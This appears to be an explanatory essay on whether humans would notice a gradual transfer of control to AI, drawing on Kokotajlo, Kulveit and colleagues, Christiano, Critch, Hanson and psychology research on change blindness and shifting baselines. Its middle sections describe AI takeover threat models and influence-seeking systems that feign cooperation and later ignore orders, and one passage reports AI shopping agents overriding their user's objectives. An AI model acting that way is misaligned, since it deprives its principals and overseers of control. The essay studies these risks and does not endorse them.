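The journalist Walter Bagehot, in *The English Constitution* (1867), drew a similar distinction between the "dignified" parts of a constitution, which inspire reverence, and its "efficient" parts, which do the governing. He counted the British Crown among the dignified parts and the Cabinet among the efficient ones. Power had moved from monarchs to ministers over generations, while the ceremonies changed little. Bagehot thought the secret of the system was that the Cabinet joined the power to make laws with the power to carry them out.

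He called the country a "disguised republic" and claimed that a cabman told to drive to Downing Street would probably never have heard of it. He compared an old constitution to an old man who has changed completely but still dresses in the fashions of his youth.

This is a real case in which effective control moved and nominal control did not, but it is weaker evidence that nobody noticed. The cabman is a joke by a writer with a low opinion of ordinary people's intelligence, and the ministers knew who was governing. A transfer can go unnoticed by some people and not by others. In Victorian Britain, at least the people who had gained the power knew they had it, but a machine network might have no one in that position.

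In a later edition, Bagehot added that the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the right to vote, took many years to show its real consequences, and that anyone writing about them in 1836 would have got them wrong. Parliament had passed the Act in public, so people knew about it but not what it would lead to. This is one observer's judgement, but it describes how a change could be public and still go unrecognised.

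Nominal control can also become ineffective much faster. On 18 May 2026, the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler it called a "tank", with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. According to Chin and colleagues, the company's investigation found that a generative AI tool had allegedly supplied the slogan when asked for a rhyme. Seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed without opening the attachments. Someone reportedly added the slogan later and never sent it for approval. The company had the right to reject the slogan, but its procedure gave it little effective control over what it published. It found out quickly because the public was furious, and the chief executive lost his job.

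### Two dates that are easy to confuse

The date when the transfer is complete may matter less than an earlier one. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo argued that people should worry about the point of no return, which he described as the day when those trying to reduce the risks from AI lose the ability to reduce them significantly. This could happen years before machines are visibly in charge.

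In one of his three examples, a superhuman AI is still confined to its developer's computers, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals and competitors will soon release their own. In another, many limited AI systems are so deeply embedded in the economy, and so profitable, that political opposition prevents anyone from slowing their development. In the third, AI tools for persuasion have made public debate so tribal that nobody can get governments to take the danger seriously. These situations are imagined, so they show that the point of no return could come before the transfer is complete, but not that it usually would.

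For the claim about networks, the point of no return is the last date on which a response, if begun, could still restore human control. Call this date P, and call completion C. Let N be the date on which people who could respond notice what is happening, and let *a* be the time they need to agree on what to do. Noticing is useful only if

N + *a* ≤ P.

C does not appear in this inequality, so people may notice before completion and still be too late, or notice after it and still have time. Even if they meet the condition, they could fail by promptly agreeing on something that doesn't work.

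Leaving *a* aside for a moment, the three dates can fall in six orders.

| Order | What happens |
|---|---|
| N, C, P | People notice while they still have control. If they fail to prevent completion, they can still reverse it for a while. |
| N, P, C | People notice in time, but they must act while they still seem to be in charge. |
| P, N, C | People still have control when they notice, but they can't avoid losing it. |
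| C, N, P | Nobody notices until control has gone, but people can still get it back. |
| C, P, N | Nobody notices until control has gone and the chance to recover it has passed. |
| P, C, N | The chance to recover control passes before completion, and nobody notices until after both. |

The full claim, that people notice the transfer only after it is complete and then can't reverse it, is true in the last two orders. In the order P, N, C, people notice before the transfer is complete, but too late to stop it.

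If people notice after completion but before the point of no return, and then argue for too long, the outcome is the same as if they had noticed too late. In Kokotajlo's example of tribal politics, people might still have the means to respond but be unable to agree to use them, so the time needed for agreement, *a*, grows without limit. An organisation can shorten *a* by deciding in advance what evidence would make it act.

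Treating P as a single date is a simplification, because influence may fade over several years. Kokotajlo acknowledged this and added that such a decline might already have begun. One could instead define P as the date on which the chance of a successful response falls below a chosen level. Either way, people are unlikely to know P in advance, so anyone relying on the inequality would have to leave a generous margin.

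### An invented agency

Some arithmetic makes the dates easier to follow. The agency in this example is invented, and so are its numbers.

A welfare agency uses a machine to decide claims and employs 1,000 caseworkers to review its decisions. The agency loses 10% of its remaining caseworkers each quarter and doesn't replace them. With fewer than 500, it can't return to deciding claims by hand. At the start, caseworkers change 20% of the machine's decisions, and this rate halves each quarter. The agency counts control as gone once the rate falls below 1%.

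After *q* quarters, the agency has 1,000 × 0.9^*q* caseworkers, who change 20% × 0.5^*q* of the machine's decisions.

| Quarter | Caseworkers | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 1 | 900 | 10% |
| 2 | 810 | 5% |
| 3 | 729 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 656 | 1.25% |
| 5 | 590 | 0.63% |
| 6 | 531 | 0.31% |
| 7 | 478 | 0.16% |

C is quarter 5, when the rate of changed decisions first falls below 1%. P is quarter 6, the last quarter in which the agency has at least 500 caseworkers.

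Suppose an audit reveals the problem in quarter 4, before the transfer is complete. Because 4 + *a* must be no more than 6, the agency has at most two quarters to agree on a response. If it takes both, it starts in quarter 6 with 531 caseworkers and can still go back to manual work, even though control was lost a quarter earlier. If it takes three, it has 478 caseworkers and can no longer do so. An audit in quarter 6 followed by immediate agreement would be just as useful as an audit in quarter 4 followed by a two-quarter delay.

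The deadline depends heavily on how quickly caseworkers leave. If 5% left each quarter, P would be quarter 13. If 15% left each quarter, P would be quarter 4, and the audit would leave no time for discussion.

C depends partly on the threshold below which control counts as gone. It would be quarter 4 with a threshold of 2% and quarter 6 with a threshold of 0.5%. P would be the same in both cases, because the threshold does not affect the number of caseworkers left.

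The rate of changed decisions is also an imperfect measure of control. It could fall because of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less closely once it has seemed reliable, but it would also fall if the machine made fewer mistakes. Even if caseworkers have almost no control over individual claims, the agency still has effective control over welfare if its managers can change the rules for claims and see the decisions change accordingly.

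### Whether people lose the ability to go back

The agency's point of no return depends on a loss of capacity. In the example, the agency loses staff, which anyone can count. But the remaining caseworkers might also get worse at working without the machine, and there is some evidence from medicine on whether this happens.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied how well doctors who had started using AI during colonoscopies performed without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can point out suspicious areas during the examination. The researchers measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

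The study looked back at 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists had performed without AI at four centres in Poland. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, they performed 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after. They found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Exposure to AI remained associated with a lower detection rate after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

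The study can't establish that AI caused the decline. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, and they compared two short periods in one country. The patients may have differed between the periods, or detection may have changed for another reason, such as the season. The review found no other direct evidence on whether clinicians lose skill after using AI. A prospective trial, in which researchers plan their measurements before the change, is better suited to the question. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) used that design with endoscopists of different levels of experience.

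Randomised experiments on simpler tasks avoid some of these problems. Chin and colleagues describe three trials by Liu and colleagues (2026), in which some participants worked with an AI assistant that the researchers then withdrew without warning. These participants then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant. Random assignment makes it much more likely that AI caused the difference. But the participants who lost the assistant also gave up on more problems, so some of the gap may reflect a loss of patience rather than ability. A drop in performance just after losing an assistant also doesn't show that people have permanently lost a skill.

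Even a modest loss of skill could bring the invented agency's deadline forward. Suppose its caseworkers became about 21% less productive at manual work, matching the proportional fall in detection in Poland. In quarter 4, its 656 caseworkers would do the work of about 518, and in quarter 5 its 590 would do the work of about 466. P would move from quarter 6 to quarter 4, the quarter of the audit. P would stay at quarter 6 if the loss were at the mild end of the study's confidence interval, and would move to quarter 2 if it were at the severe end. Nobody knows whether caseworkers would lose skill as endoscopists may have done, so these dates show only how sensitive the deadline is to such a loss.

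A company can sometimes regain capacity it has lost. The payments company Klarna reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats, and it credited AI chatbots when it reduced its workforce. It later admitted it had gone too far and started hiring again. Klarna had not passed its point of no return, partly because there were still people to hire. A company would find it harder to recover if all its competitors had made the same cuts years earlier and nobody had trained for the job since.

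A loss of skill could be harder to track than a loss of staff. Budzyń and colleagues could measure the decline in Polish doctors' unaided detection rate only because the doctors still performed some colonoscopies without AI. A hospital that used AI for every examination would have no unaided rate to check. Its results might improve while its doctors became less able to work without AI, and the hospital might not find out until the system broke down.

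## How control could pass in acceptable steps

A hospital has good reason to use AI for every examination, because AI may point out growths that doctors miss. According to the second premise, a society could hand over control in the same way, by steps that seem sensible to the people who take them. Defending the premise requires explaining why these steps would add up to a loss of control that few people would have chosen.

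### Why institutions have served people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest explanation. It starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, though with terrible exceptions. This is partly because people act deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions have also had to meet people's needs because they could not run without people. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate action, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

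Firms need workers, so they pay them, and the workers spend the money on things they want. Payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate people and sometimes to grant them political rights. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Cultures need people to carry them, so an ideology that ruins the community of its believers tends to die out, which limits the harm it can do.

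Earlier machines left this dependence in place because they took over only narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but someone still has to decide what to calculate and what the answer means. The rest of the argument depends on AI being able to do that part too, for less than people charge.

1. Organisations replace people with AI wherever it is cheaper or better, so they depend on people less.
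2. People's deliberate influence weakens too. A strike achieves little if the employer can carry on without the strikers.
3. Where an institution already rewards harmful behaviour, AI collects the reward more efficiently. For example, a media company that profits from compulsive viewing gets better at causing it.
4. The loss of influence in one institution makes it harder for people to defend themselves in the others.
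5. Eventually people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and at worst they cannot secure food or land.

The best historical support for this argument comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that such states can act more independently of their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it became a large oil producer and remained a democracy, perhaps because it already had strong institutions. The comparison supports the idea that people lose influence when a state stops needing them, but not that they fail to notice, since people in an oil monarchy know who rules them.

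### Why people would take the steps

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to be the main reason control passes to machines. A firm that insists on close human supervision may lose customers to a rival that decides faster and charges less. AI also spreads more easily than human skill, because a firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computers, while a new accountant takes years to train. Governments tax and regulate human labour more heavily than AI, which makes people comparatively expensive. Governments also face competitive pressure, especially in defence, where each fears falling behind the others.

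Some of these steps can happen before AI replaces anyone. If people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer students will train for it and employers will spend less on teaching them. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It would bring forward the point of no return, as the loss of caseworkers did in the invented welfare agency.

At first, people would often keep their jobs and work alongside AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, argues that workers will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with autonomous agents. People on such a team might let the AI distort their judgement, but the team could still win business because it was faster. An increasing amount of important work would then reflect values that people working alone would not have expressed. The study does not treat deference as harmful in itself,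 and a patient loses nothing by accepting a correct diagnosis from a machine.

The early steps may also reward the people who take them. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, describes a financial firm whose AI trades better than its rivals and politicians who win elections with help from AI advisers. Their early gains in power encourage others to copy them. Later, a company's board tries to overrule its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

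Wages could be just as reassuring. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages rise while automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Workers who relied on their pay for a warning would get it late. The model assumes that full automation will happen, so it illustrates how the warning could be delayed but doesn't show that it would be.

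Kulveit and colleagues distinguish absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have better tools and wider audiences for their art than ever but little influence over the states around them. The comparison shows that a culture can flourish while being marginal, but it is poor evidence that people don't notice losing power, since Indigenous peoples have protested about their loss of land and power for centuries.

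### One chain through the economy, the state and culture

The following chain is invented, but it uses the kinds of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

1. A country's accountancy firms let AI prepare their clients' accounts. Fees fall, and firms that keep a large human staff lose business.
2. The firms hire fewer graduates, and fewer students choose accountancy. The same thing happens in law, insurance and design.
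3. The treasury collects less income tax from professionals and more tax from the few companies that supply the AI. Ministers start to worry more about those companies moving abroad than about unhappy professionals.
4. The government gives displaced workers a generous monthly payment. The state once depended on their taxes, and now they depend on its money.
5. The AI companies spend some of their profits on lobbying, advertising and buying news services. Displaced workers have more free time and spend much of it with AI companions, or reading news that AI has chosen for them.
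6. Many voters come to see the law that a human accountant must sign company accounts as an expensive relic, and parliament repeals it.
7. Companies file accounts that no person has read. This saves money and removes the last reason to train accountants.

The monthly payment shows why the process may be hard to stop. It solves an economic problem, but it makes people more dependent on the state at a time when the state needs them less. Kulveit and colleagues argue that many remedies ease a problem in one area but add to one in another. For example, a government that regulated AI companions and AI news to protect its citizens' culture would gain power over what those citizens read.

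Some of these links already exist. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to influence both governments and public attitudes. The public still learned that smoking was deadly, and many governments restricted it, so money can delay a response for decades without preventing it.

The chain could also break. The treasury could tax the AI companies more heavily, and parliament could keep the law on signatures. Displaced accountants could still vote and would have more time for politics. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios of this kind for assuming that technological progress continues uninterrupted. If each of the six transitions in the chain had an 80% chance of happening once the earlier ones had happened, the whole chain would have only about a 26% chance. But many other chains could lead to the same result even if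 this one failed.

The accountants would notice immediately that they had lost their jobs, and parliament would repeal the law in public, but people could still miss how these events fit together. Kulveit and colleagues say humans would "not necessarily" notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. Their reason is that pressure on each institution spreads to the others, but this mainly explains why the transfer would be hard to stop. They mention only briefly that people might be unable to recognise some of the harms in advance.

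### Targets that come apart from goals

The AI researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He argues that trial and error works well for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, such as persuading someone to vote for a candidate, but badly for goals that are harder to measure, such as helping that person decide whether to. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap, so that society increasingly gets what it can measure.

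Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report half of them. The town puts an AI system in charge of its police service and rewards it for lowering the number of reports, which starts at 500. Preventing a tenth of the burglaries would lower it to 450. Making the reporting form so tedious that residents reported only 40% of burglaries would lower it to 400, earning the system a better score without making residents any safer. Burglaries could then rise to 1,200 and the town would still receive only 480 reports, which could mislead it into thinking burglary had fallen.

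The town could solve this problem by asking a sample of households whether they had been burgled. Christiano expects such repairs to work until the systems become too complex for people to repair by reasoning about them. People would then have to leave the repairs to automated trial and error too. That process has its own measurable target, which can also differ from what people want.

In this account, many people vaguely sense that something has gone wrong. But educated opinion remains divided, partly because people really are getting richer, and Christiano doubts that there will be "any discrete point where consensus recognizes" the failure. People lack common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that others know it, and so on. Thousands of residents might privately distrust the burglary figures but do nothing because each thinks he is the only one.

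Christiano also describes a more sudden ending. Training might produce systems that seek influence and behave well only because good behaviour brings them more influence. Stricter tests could worsen the problem by selecting the systems that are best at passing them. If a war or a cyberattack then put people in a situation they could not recover from, these systems would have no further reason to cooperate. In a quieter variant, military leaders issue an order and find that their automated forces ignore it.

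People might get little warning that they are losing control. Christiano suggests that if they promptly correct every small failure, they may never see a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to act. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he said that people could not take back work they had delegated to billions of AI systems, because those systems would by then be doing almost everything and giving the work back would conflict with their goals.

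### Firms that stop needing customers

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, blames competition between firms. His story begins with software that helps managers make profitable decisions.

1. The software becomes good enough to manage staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind.
2. Highly automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, because they negotiate faster than companies run by people.
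3. Together they can make everything they need, so they form a "production web" that no longer requires human workers or suppliers.
4. They continue to sell people cheap goods. Competition law in the story judges companies by whether consumers benefit, so it is hard to bring a case against them.
5. People realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, but they now depend on the companies and cannot stop them.
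6. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating instead of being bypassed, and the ending stays the same. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Similarly, restraining one company would not change much if competition pushed another into its place.

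Critch's ending requires software whose real objectives differ from the ones people intended, as well as competition. He includes this in the story by making the companies' objectives the opaque product of training. Competition alone doesn't explain why the companies would stop serving their owners, because a fully automated company could trade just as quickly and still pay its profits to shareholders, who would spend some of them on food and clean water.

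### Fragility and dependence

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, proposes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) that a series of lesser harms could weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. For example, a country's banks, hospitals and power companies might all rely on AI software with the same undiscovered flaw, while faked videos teach people to distrust official announcements. The country could live with either problem alone, but if an attacker used the flaw to cut off the electricity, many people might not believe the emergency instructions. Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss an earlier version of the paper, quote Kasirzadeh's comparison of this gradual process to a frog staying in slowly heated water.

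People would certainly notice this collapse, but they might not notice beforehand that their society had become fragile, because ordinary life does not test its resilience. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents. Much of the remedy it proposes therefore concerns how society integrates AI and provides for people's needs.

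*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people could lose control mainly by coming to depend on AI. AI systems start by writing emails, then manage projects and departments, and finally run supply chains too large for any person to oversee. More AI is then needed just to keep pace with the AI already in use. People forget how to do the work, and switching the systems off would destroy their livelihoods. Armed forces can't give up AI either, because an enemy that kept it would win.

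This resembles Kaczynski's passage, but Hendrycks and colleagues compare the systems to an electricity grid, which no country can shut down without enormous harm. The comparison also suggests a limit to their argument, because governments that depend on a grid still decide who runs it, what it may charge and which power stations to close. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues more generally that dependence need not lead to disempowerment, which becomes permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it.

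The accounts differ in whether they require deceptive AI and in what they expect people to notice.

| How people lose control | Does it require deceptive AI? | What people notice |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions no longer need people | No | Separate losses, though perhaps not how they add up |
| Systems pursue measurable targets | The slow version involves manipulation learned by trial and error, and the sudden one involves systems that pretend to be cooperative | A vague problem they can't agree on, or a sudden breakdown |
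| Automated firms trade with one another | No | The whole danger, but too late to stop the firms |
| Harms weaken resilience | No, though people may use AI to deceive one another | Individual harms, then the collapse |
| Dependence becomes too costly to undo | No | Probably the rising cost of turning back |

None of these accounts clearly predicts that everyone would remain unaware until the transfer was complete. Christiano comes closest, but even he expects widespread unease. In terms of the inequality N + *a* ≤ P, these writers mostly fear that the point of no return (P) will come early or that people will take a long time to agree on a response (*a*). Only some also expect people to notice late (N). Their accounts therefore support the premises about acceptable steps and irreversibility much more than the one about recognition.

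### Whether cleverer agents escape control

The economist Robin Hanson objected to Christiano's account in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). Economists have long studied what happens when one party, the principal, pays another, the agent, to act for him, as a client pays a lawyer or a company pays a manager. An agent who knows things the principal doesn't can keep some of the benefit, called an agency rent. Hanson reads Christiano as fearing that these rents would grow so fast as AI improved that people would end up disastrously worse off.

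Hanson finds no support for this in the research. Economic models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, so they already describe agents of unlimited intelligence, and the losses they predict are typically modest. He gives the example of a twelve-year-old king who has to choose people to manage his kingdom, and suspects that the king would do better with cleverer managers. Hanson argues that anyone who thinks AI is different should explain why.

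Christiano has replied that his scenario requires only ordinary agency rents, as long as AI systems can accumulate them. Suppose, for illustration, that AI systems control 1% of the world's wealth and their holdings grow by 10% a year, while human wealth grows by 3%. After about 70 years, people would be almost eight times richer, but their share of the world's wealth would have fallen from 99% to half.

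This example answers the point about people becoming poorer, but it gives less support to the claim that people would not recognize the transfer. A statistical office that published the two figures every year would give people decades of warning. The example also assumes that AI systems can keep what they earn. Hanson accepts that they might come to control most capital under some property rules, but legislators can choose those rules.

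Stuart Armstrong responded to the boy king example in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019). He argued that agency models generally assume somebody can enforce contracts, but courts might be unable to enforce them against powerful AI. A young king has courtiers who watch one another and laws that protect his title. He will also grow up, whereas people would not catch up with their AI managers in the same way.

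According to Hanson, agency problems are worse when agents can hide information and actions from the principal and from other agents, and when they can easily coordinate. Copies of one AI model might coordinate very easily. Developers can test for this, so the research helps show what to look for even though it doesn't predict a disaster.

A comment below Hanson's article reports an experiment by Phelps and Ranson (2023), who gave two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a simple online shopping task that put them in conflict with the person they were acting for. Agents built on both models overrode that person's objectives. This shows that AI agents can act against the people they represent, but the models are long out of date and a shopping task can't show whether agents would accumulate power.

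### Whether slow adoption leaves time for correction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI resembles electricity or the internet. According to a course page from Aalborg University, they expect its effects to take decades to unfold and think existing institutions are enough to keep people in control.

Their argument rests on how new technologies spread. In slides on the same work, Narayanan distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building products on it, and adopting those products. He sees a large gap between models and useful products. An AI model might pass an accountancy exam years before an accountancy firm adapts its software, insurance and routines to it. That delay would give regulators time to find out what goes wrong.

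*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that a gradual transformation could still differ in kind from earlier ones. This answers the claim that AI is normal, but not the claim that slow change leaves time for correction. Slow change gives people longer to respond, but it also makes each year's change smaller and easier to ignore.

Repeated surveys can give some idea of how fast businesses are adopting AI. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Suppose the share answering yes rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, half of US businesses would be using AI a little under five years later. Adoption rarely follows a straight line, so this estimate is rough.

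The Census question measures whether a business uses AI, not how much it leaves to AI. A baker who asks a chatbot to reword a sign counts as a user, and so does an insurer that lets AI settle claims without review.

The consulting firm McKinsey comes closer to measuring delegation in its recurring survey on the state of AI, which asks companies whether they are scaling AI agents. In 2025, only a minority said they were. A company counts as scaling agents if it is extending their use beyond trials, even in only one department. McKinsey relies on what companies tell it and earns money advising them on AI.

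The same survey casts some doubt on the role of competition, at least so far. Most companies reported that AI had no effect on their operating profit, so those that hold back from using it are probably not yet losing much. The accounts of Kulveit, Critch and Hendrycks all depend on companies being unable to hold back.

Neither survey covers whether managers can still overrule the AI, or how often they do. A company that uses hundreds of agents but reviews every important decision could keep more control than one that follows a single agent without checking it. The surveys show that some companies are taking steps of the kind the premise describes, but they don't show that effective control is passing to the AI.

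### Whether owners and voters keep control

Even if AI did most of the work, people would still own the companies and elect the governments. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper, proposes a form of legal entity for AI agents and considers the worry that this would speed up gradual disempowerment. Part of its answer is that people will "retain the power to vote, elect representatives, and regulate AI". Shareholders would also keep their right to profits, which might be far larger than today's.

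Kulveit and colleagues cite a historical counterexample from the AI researcher Beren Millidge. English landowners entered the industrial revolution in a very strong position, yet they lost power to entrepreneurs. Owning land gave them no claim to the new wealth from factories. But someone who owns shares in AI companies is better placed, because those shares are a claim on the new source of wealth.

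Having a right to a company's profits is also different from being able to direct the company. Christiano imagines investors who own ever more valuable shares and try to use their profits to change the world, while their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Voters could be in a similar position. Kulveit and colleagues describe politicians who formally make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Like the British Crown, such politicians would have formal power but little actual control, but they might not know it.

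Legal rights would still matter because people could use them to test their control and act on the result. A parliament that suspected its AI advisers could pass a law against their advice and see whether officials carried it out. Shareholders could order a company to keep human accountants and accept lower profits. Both steps would have serious drawbacks and might help competitors, but people could still take them. To answer this objection, someone would have to show that such orders would fail or that people would never agree to give them. Kulveit and Christiano describe how either could happen, but they don't show that either would.

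These rights would not protect everyone equally. A person who has lost his job and owns no shares has only his vote, one among millions. If owners kept control of the machines while most people lost their wages, the majority would lose power to the owners rather than to the machines.

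## Whether individuals notice slow change and machine error

The third premise, that people do not recognise a transfer of control while it is under way, is partly a claim about psychology. Take a clerk who pays a company's invoices with the help of a program, which approves slightly more of them by itself each month. She could miss what is happening in three ways:

- She doesn't perceive the change, because each month looks like the one before.
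- She perceives it but judges it normal, because the program has approved most invoices for as long as she can easily remember.
- She stops checking the program's work, so she misses its mistakes.

Each failure needs a different remedy. Last year's figures would help the clerk if she can't perceive the change, but they may not help if she has stopped checking, because she may already have them and not be reading them. Psychologists and other researchers have studied all three failures, but with photographs, weather and flight simulators rather than transfers of control.

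### The boiling frog

People who warn of slow dangers often tell the story of a frog that jumps out of boiling water but stays in a slowly warming pan until it cooks. The experiments behind the story gave mixed results. In 1869 the German physiologist Friedrich Goltz found that a frog whose brain he had removed stayed in slowly heated water, while an intact frog tried to escape. Experiments by Fratscher in 1875 suggested that frogs would stay if the heating was gradual enough.

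Modern biologists who have looked into the boiling frog story reject it. A frog depends on its surroundings for warmth and controls its temperature by moving, so it will leave gradually heated water if it can. The biologists also say that a frog dropped into boiling water would die rather than jump out.

None of this is evidence about people. The comparison also fails because someone who loses influence over how banks set their lending rules feels nothing like the heat on a frog's skin, which suggests that people would be less likely to notice.

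### Changes in plain view

People often miss large changes that happen during a brief interruption, such as a blink or a cut in a film. In one experiment, many did not notice when a different person took the place of the stranger they were talking to. Psychologists call this change blindness. Most assumed it required an interruption, because a change in plain view would attract attention.

*Change blindness in the absence of a visual disruption* (Simons, Franconeri and Reimer, 2000) tested that assumption with photographs that dissolved into altered versions over 12 seconds. In some, an object such as a chimney faded in or out, and in others something changed colour. Participants knew to look for a change, and afterwards they clicked where they thought it had happened.

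Other participants saw the original photograph for about 11 seconds, then a blank screen for a quarter of a second, then the altered version. Another group saw only one version and guessed what the researchers might change. Earlier, nine people had seen each original switch directly to its altered version.

| How the change appeared | Object added or removed: located | Colour changed: located |
|---|---|---|
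| Direct switch | 97% | 92% |
| Gradual, over 12 seconds | 64% | 31% |
| Switch after a blank screen | 57% | 41% |
| No change shown, guessing only | 16% | 20% |

Some correct clicks must have been lucky, so the colour results overstate how many changes people saw. If people who missed a change guessed as well as the guessing group did, participants saw only about 14% of the gradual colour changes ((31 − 20) ÷ (100 − 20) ≈ 0.14). Bigger changes were no easier to find than smaller ones.

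Simons and colleagues suggest that people watching a gradual change expect it to draw their attention, so they don't try to memorise the scene. When they expect a blank screen, they know they will have to remember what came before. One woman in a pilot study chose to memorise the colours at the start, close her eyes until the end, and then look for differences. The researchers call their explanation speculative, and the advantage of the blank screen for colour changes only just reached statistical significance, with 12 people in each group.

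Looking at a photograph for twelve seconds is very different from living in a society for twenty years. The participants had nothing else to do and could see the whole scene, so people going about their lives would probably do worse. But the top row of the table is encouraging, because people found nearly all of the same changes when one picture directly replaced the other. Those who missed a change were able to see the difference but no longer had the earlier picture to compare it with.

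A society can keep a record of its earlier state. If a welfare agency published the share of claims decided by people ten years ago beside this year's share, its readers would be in the position of those nine people. But someone has to choose what to record before it changes. A statistical office records only what it has decided to count, whereas a photograph captures everything in view, including the chimney that nobody thought important.

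### When the unusual becomes normal

A person may notice a change and still consider it unimportant. This can happen because of a shifting baseline, a standard of what is normal that moves with recent experience. The biologist Daniel Pauly described the problem in fisheries in 1995. Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks of its early career as normal, so it underestimated how far stocks had already declined.

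*Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) measured how quickly people's sense of normal weather changes. The researchers collected 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States, written by 12.8 million users between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts containing weather words and compared the temperature with the local average for the same week in 1981–1990. Some counties had warmed since then and others had cooled, so the researchers could estimate how the temperatures people had already experienced affected what they found worth mentioning.

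In cold places and seasons, a week 3°C colder than the old average prompted extra comment at first, but no longer did after about five years of such weeks. People appeared to compare the weather with what they had experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four. Hot, humid weather seemed to become unremarkable faster, but that estimate is less certain.

People had apparently stopped remarking on weather that still made them unhappy. To check whether it had stopped bothering them, the researchers measured the mood of posts that didn't mention weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts gloomier, and this effect remained after five to ten years of exposure.

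Some arithmetic shows how such a standard could hide a very large change. Suppose a quantity *T* changes by the same amount *r* every year, and people compare its present value with a weighted average of its values between two and eight years ago. The difference they see is

*r* × *L*,

where *L* is the average age, in years, of the experience they compare it with. The difference doesn't depend on how long the change has been going on. For example, suppose people make 90% of an insurer's decisions and their share falls by one percentage point a year. With equal weights, *L* is 5, so an employee always sees a drop of five points. She sees the same drop in year 10, when people still make 80% of the decisions, and in year 60, when they make 30%. (The weights that Moore and colleagues estimated favour recent years, so the drop would look even smaller.)

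They made a similar calculation with climate projections for a high-emissions future. The United States becomes far hotter this century when measured against a fixed standard, but temperatures stay only slightly above normal when measured against the moving one, and about one year in four seems cooler than usual.

By the same formula, if the yearly change doubles, so does the difference people see. Someone in 2026 who compares an office with the same office five years earlier, before ChatGPT, is unlikely to find the difference small. A shifting baseline therefore hides a transfer that takes generations, as Butler's scholar imagined, better than one that takes a decade.

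The weather result also has limits. People who post less about hot Junes may still know that Junes have got hotter, and might describe the change accurately if asked. Twitter users are not a cross-section of the public either. Moore and colleagues add that they studied only average temperatures, and that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to. Most importantly, scientists discovered global warming anyway, because they used thermometers and written records, a fixed standard that anyone could consult, instead of their own sense of what was normal.

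### The same trend as yes or no

Presentation can make a slow trend look larger. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told participants about an invented town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph that showed only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs.

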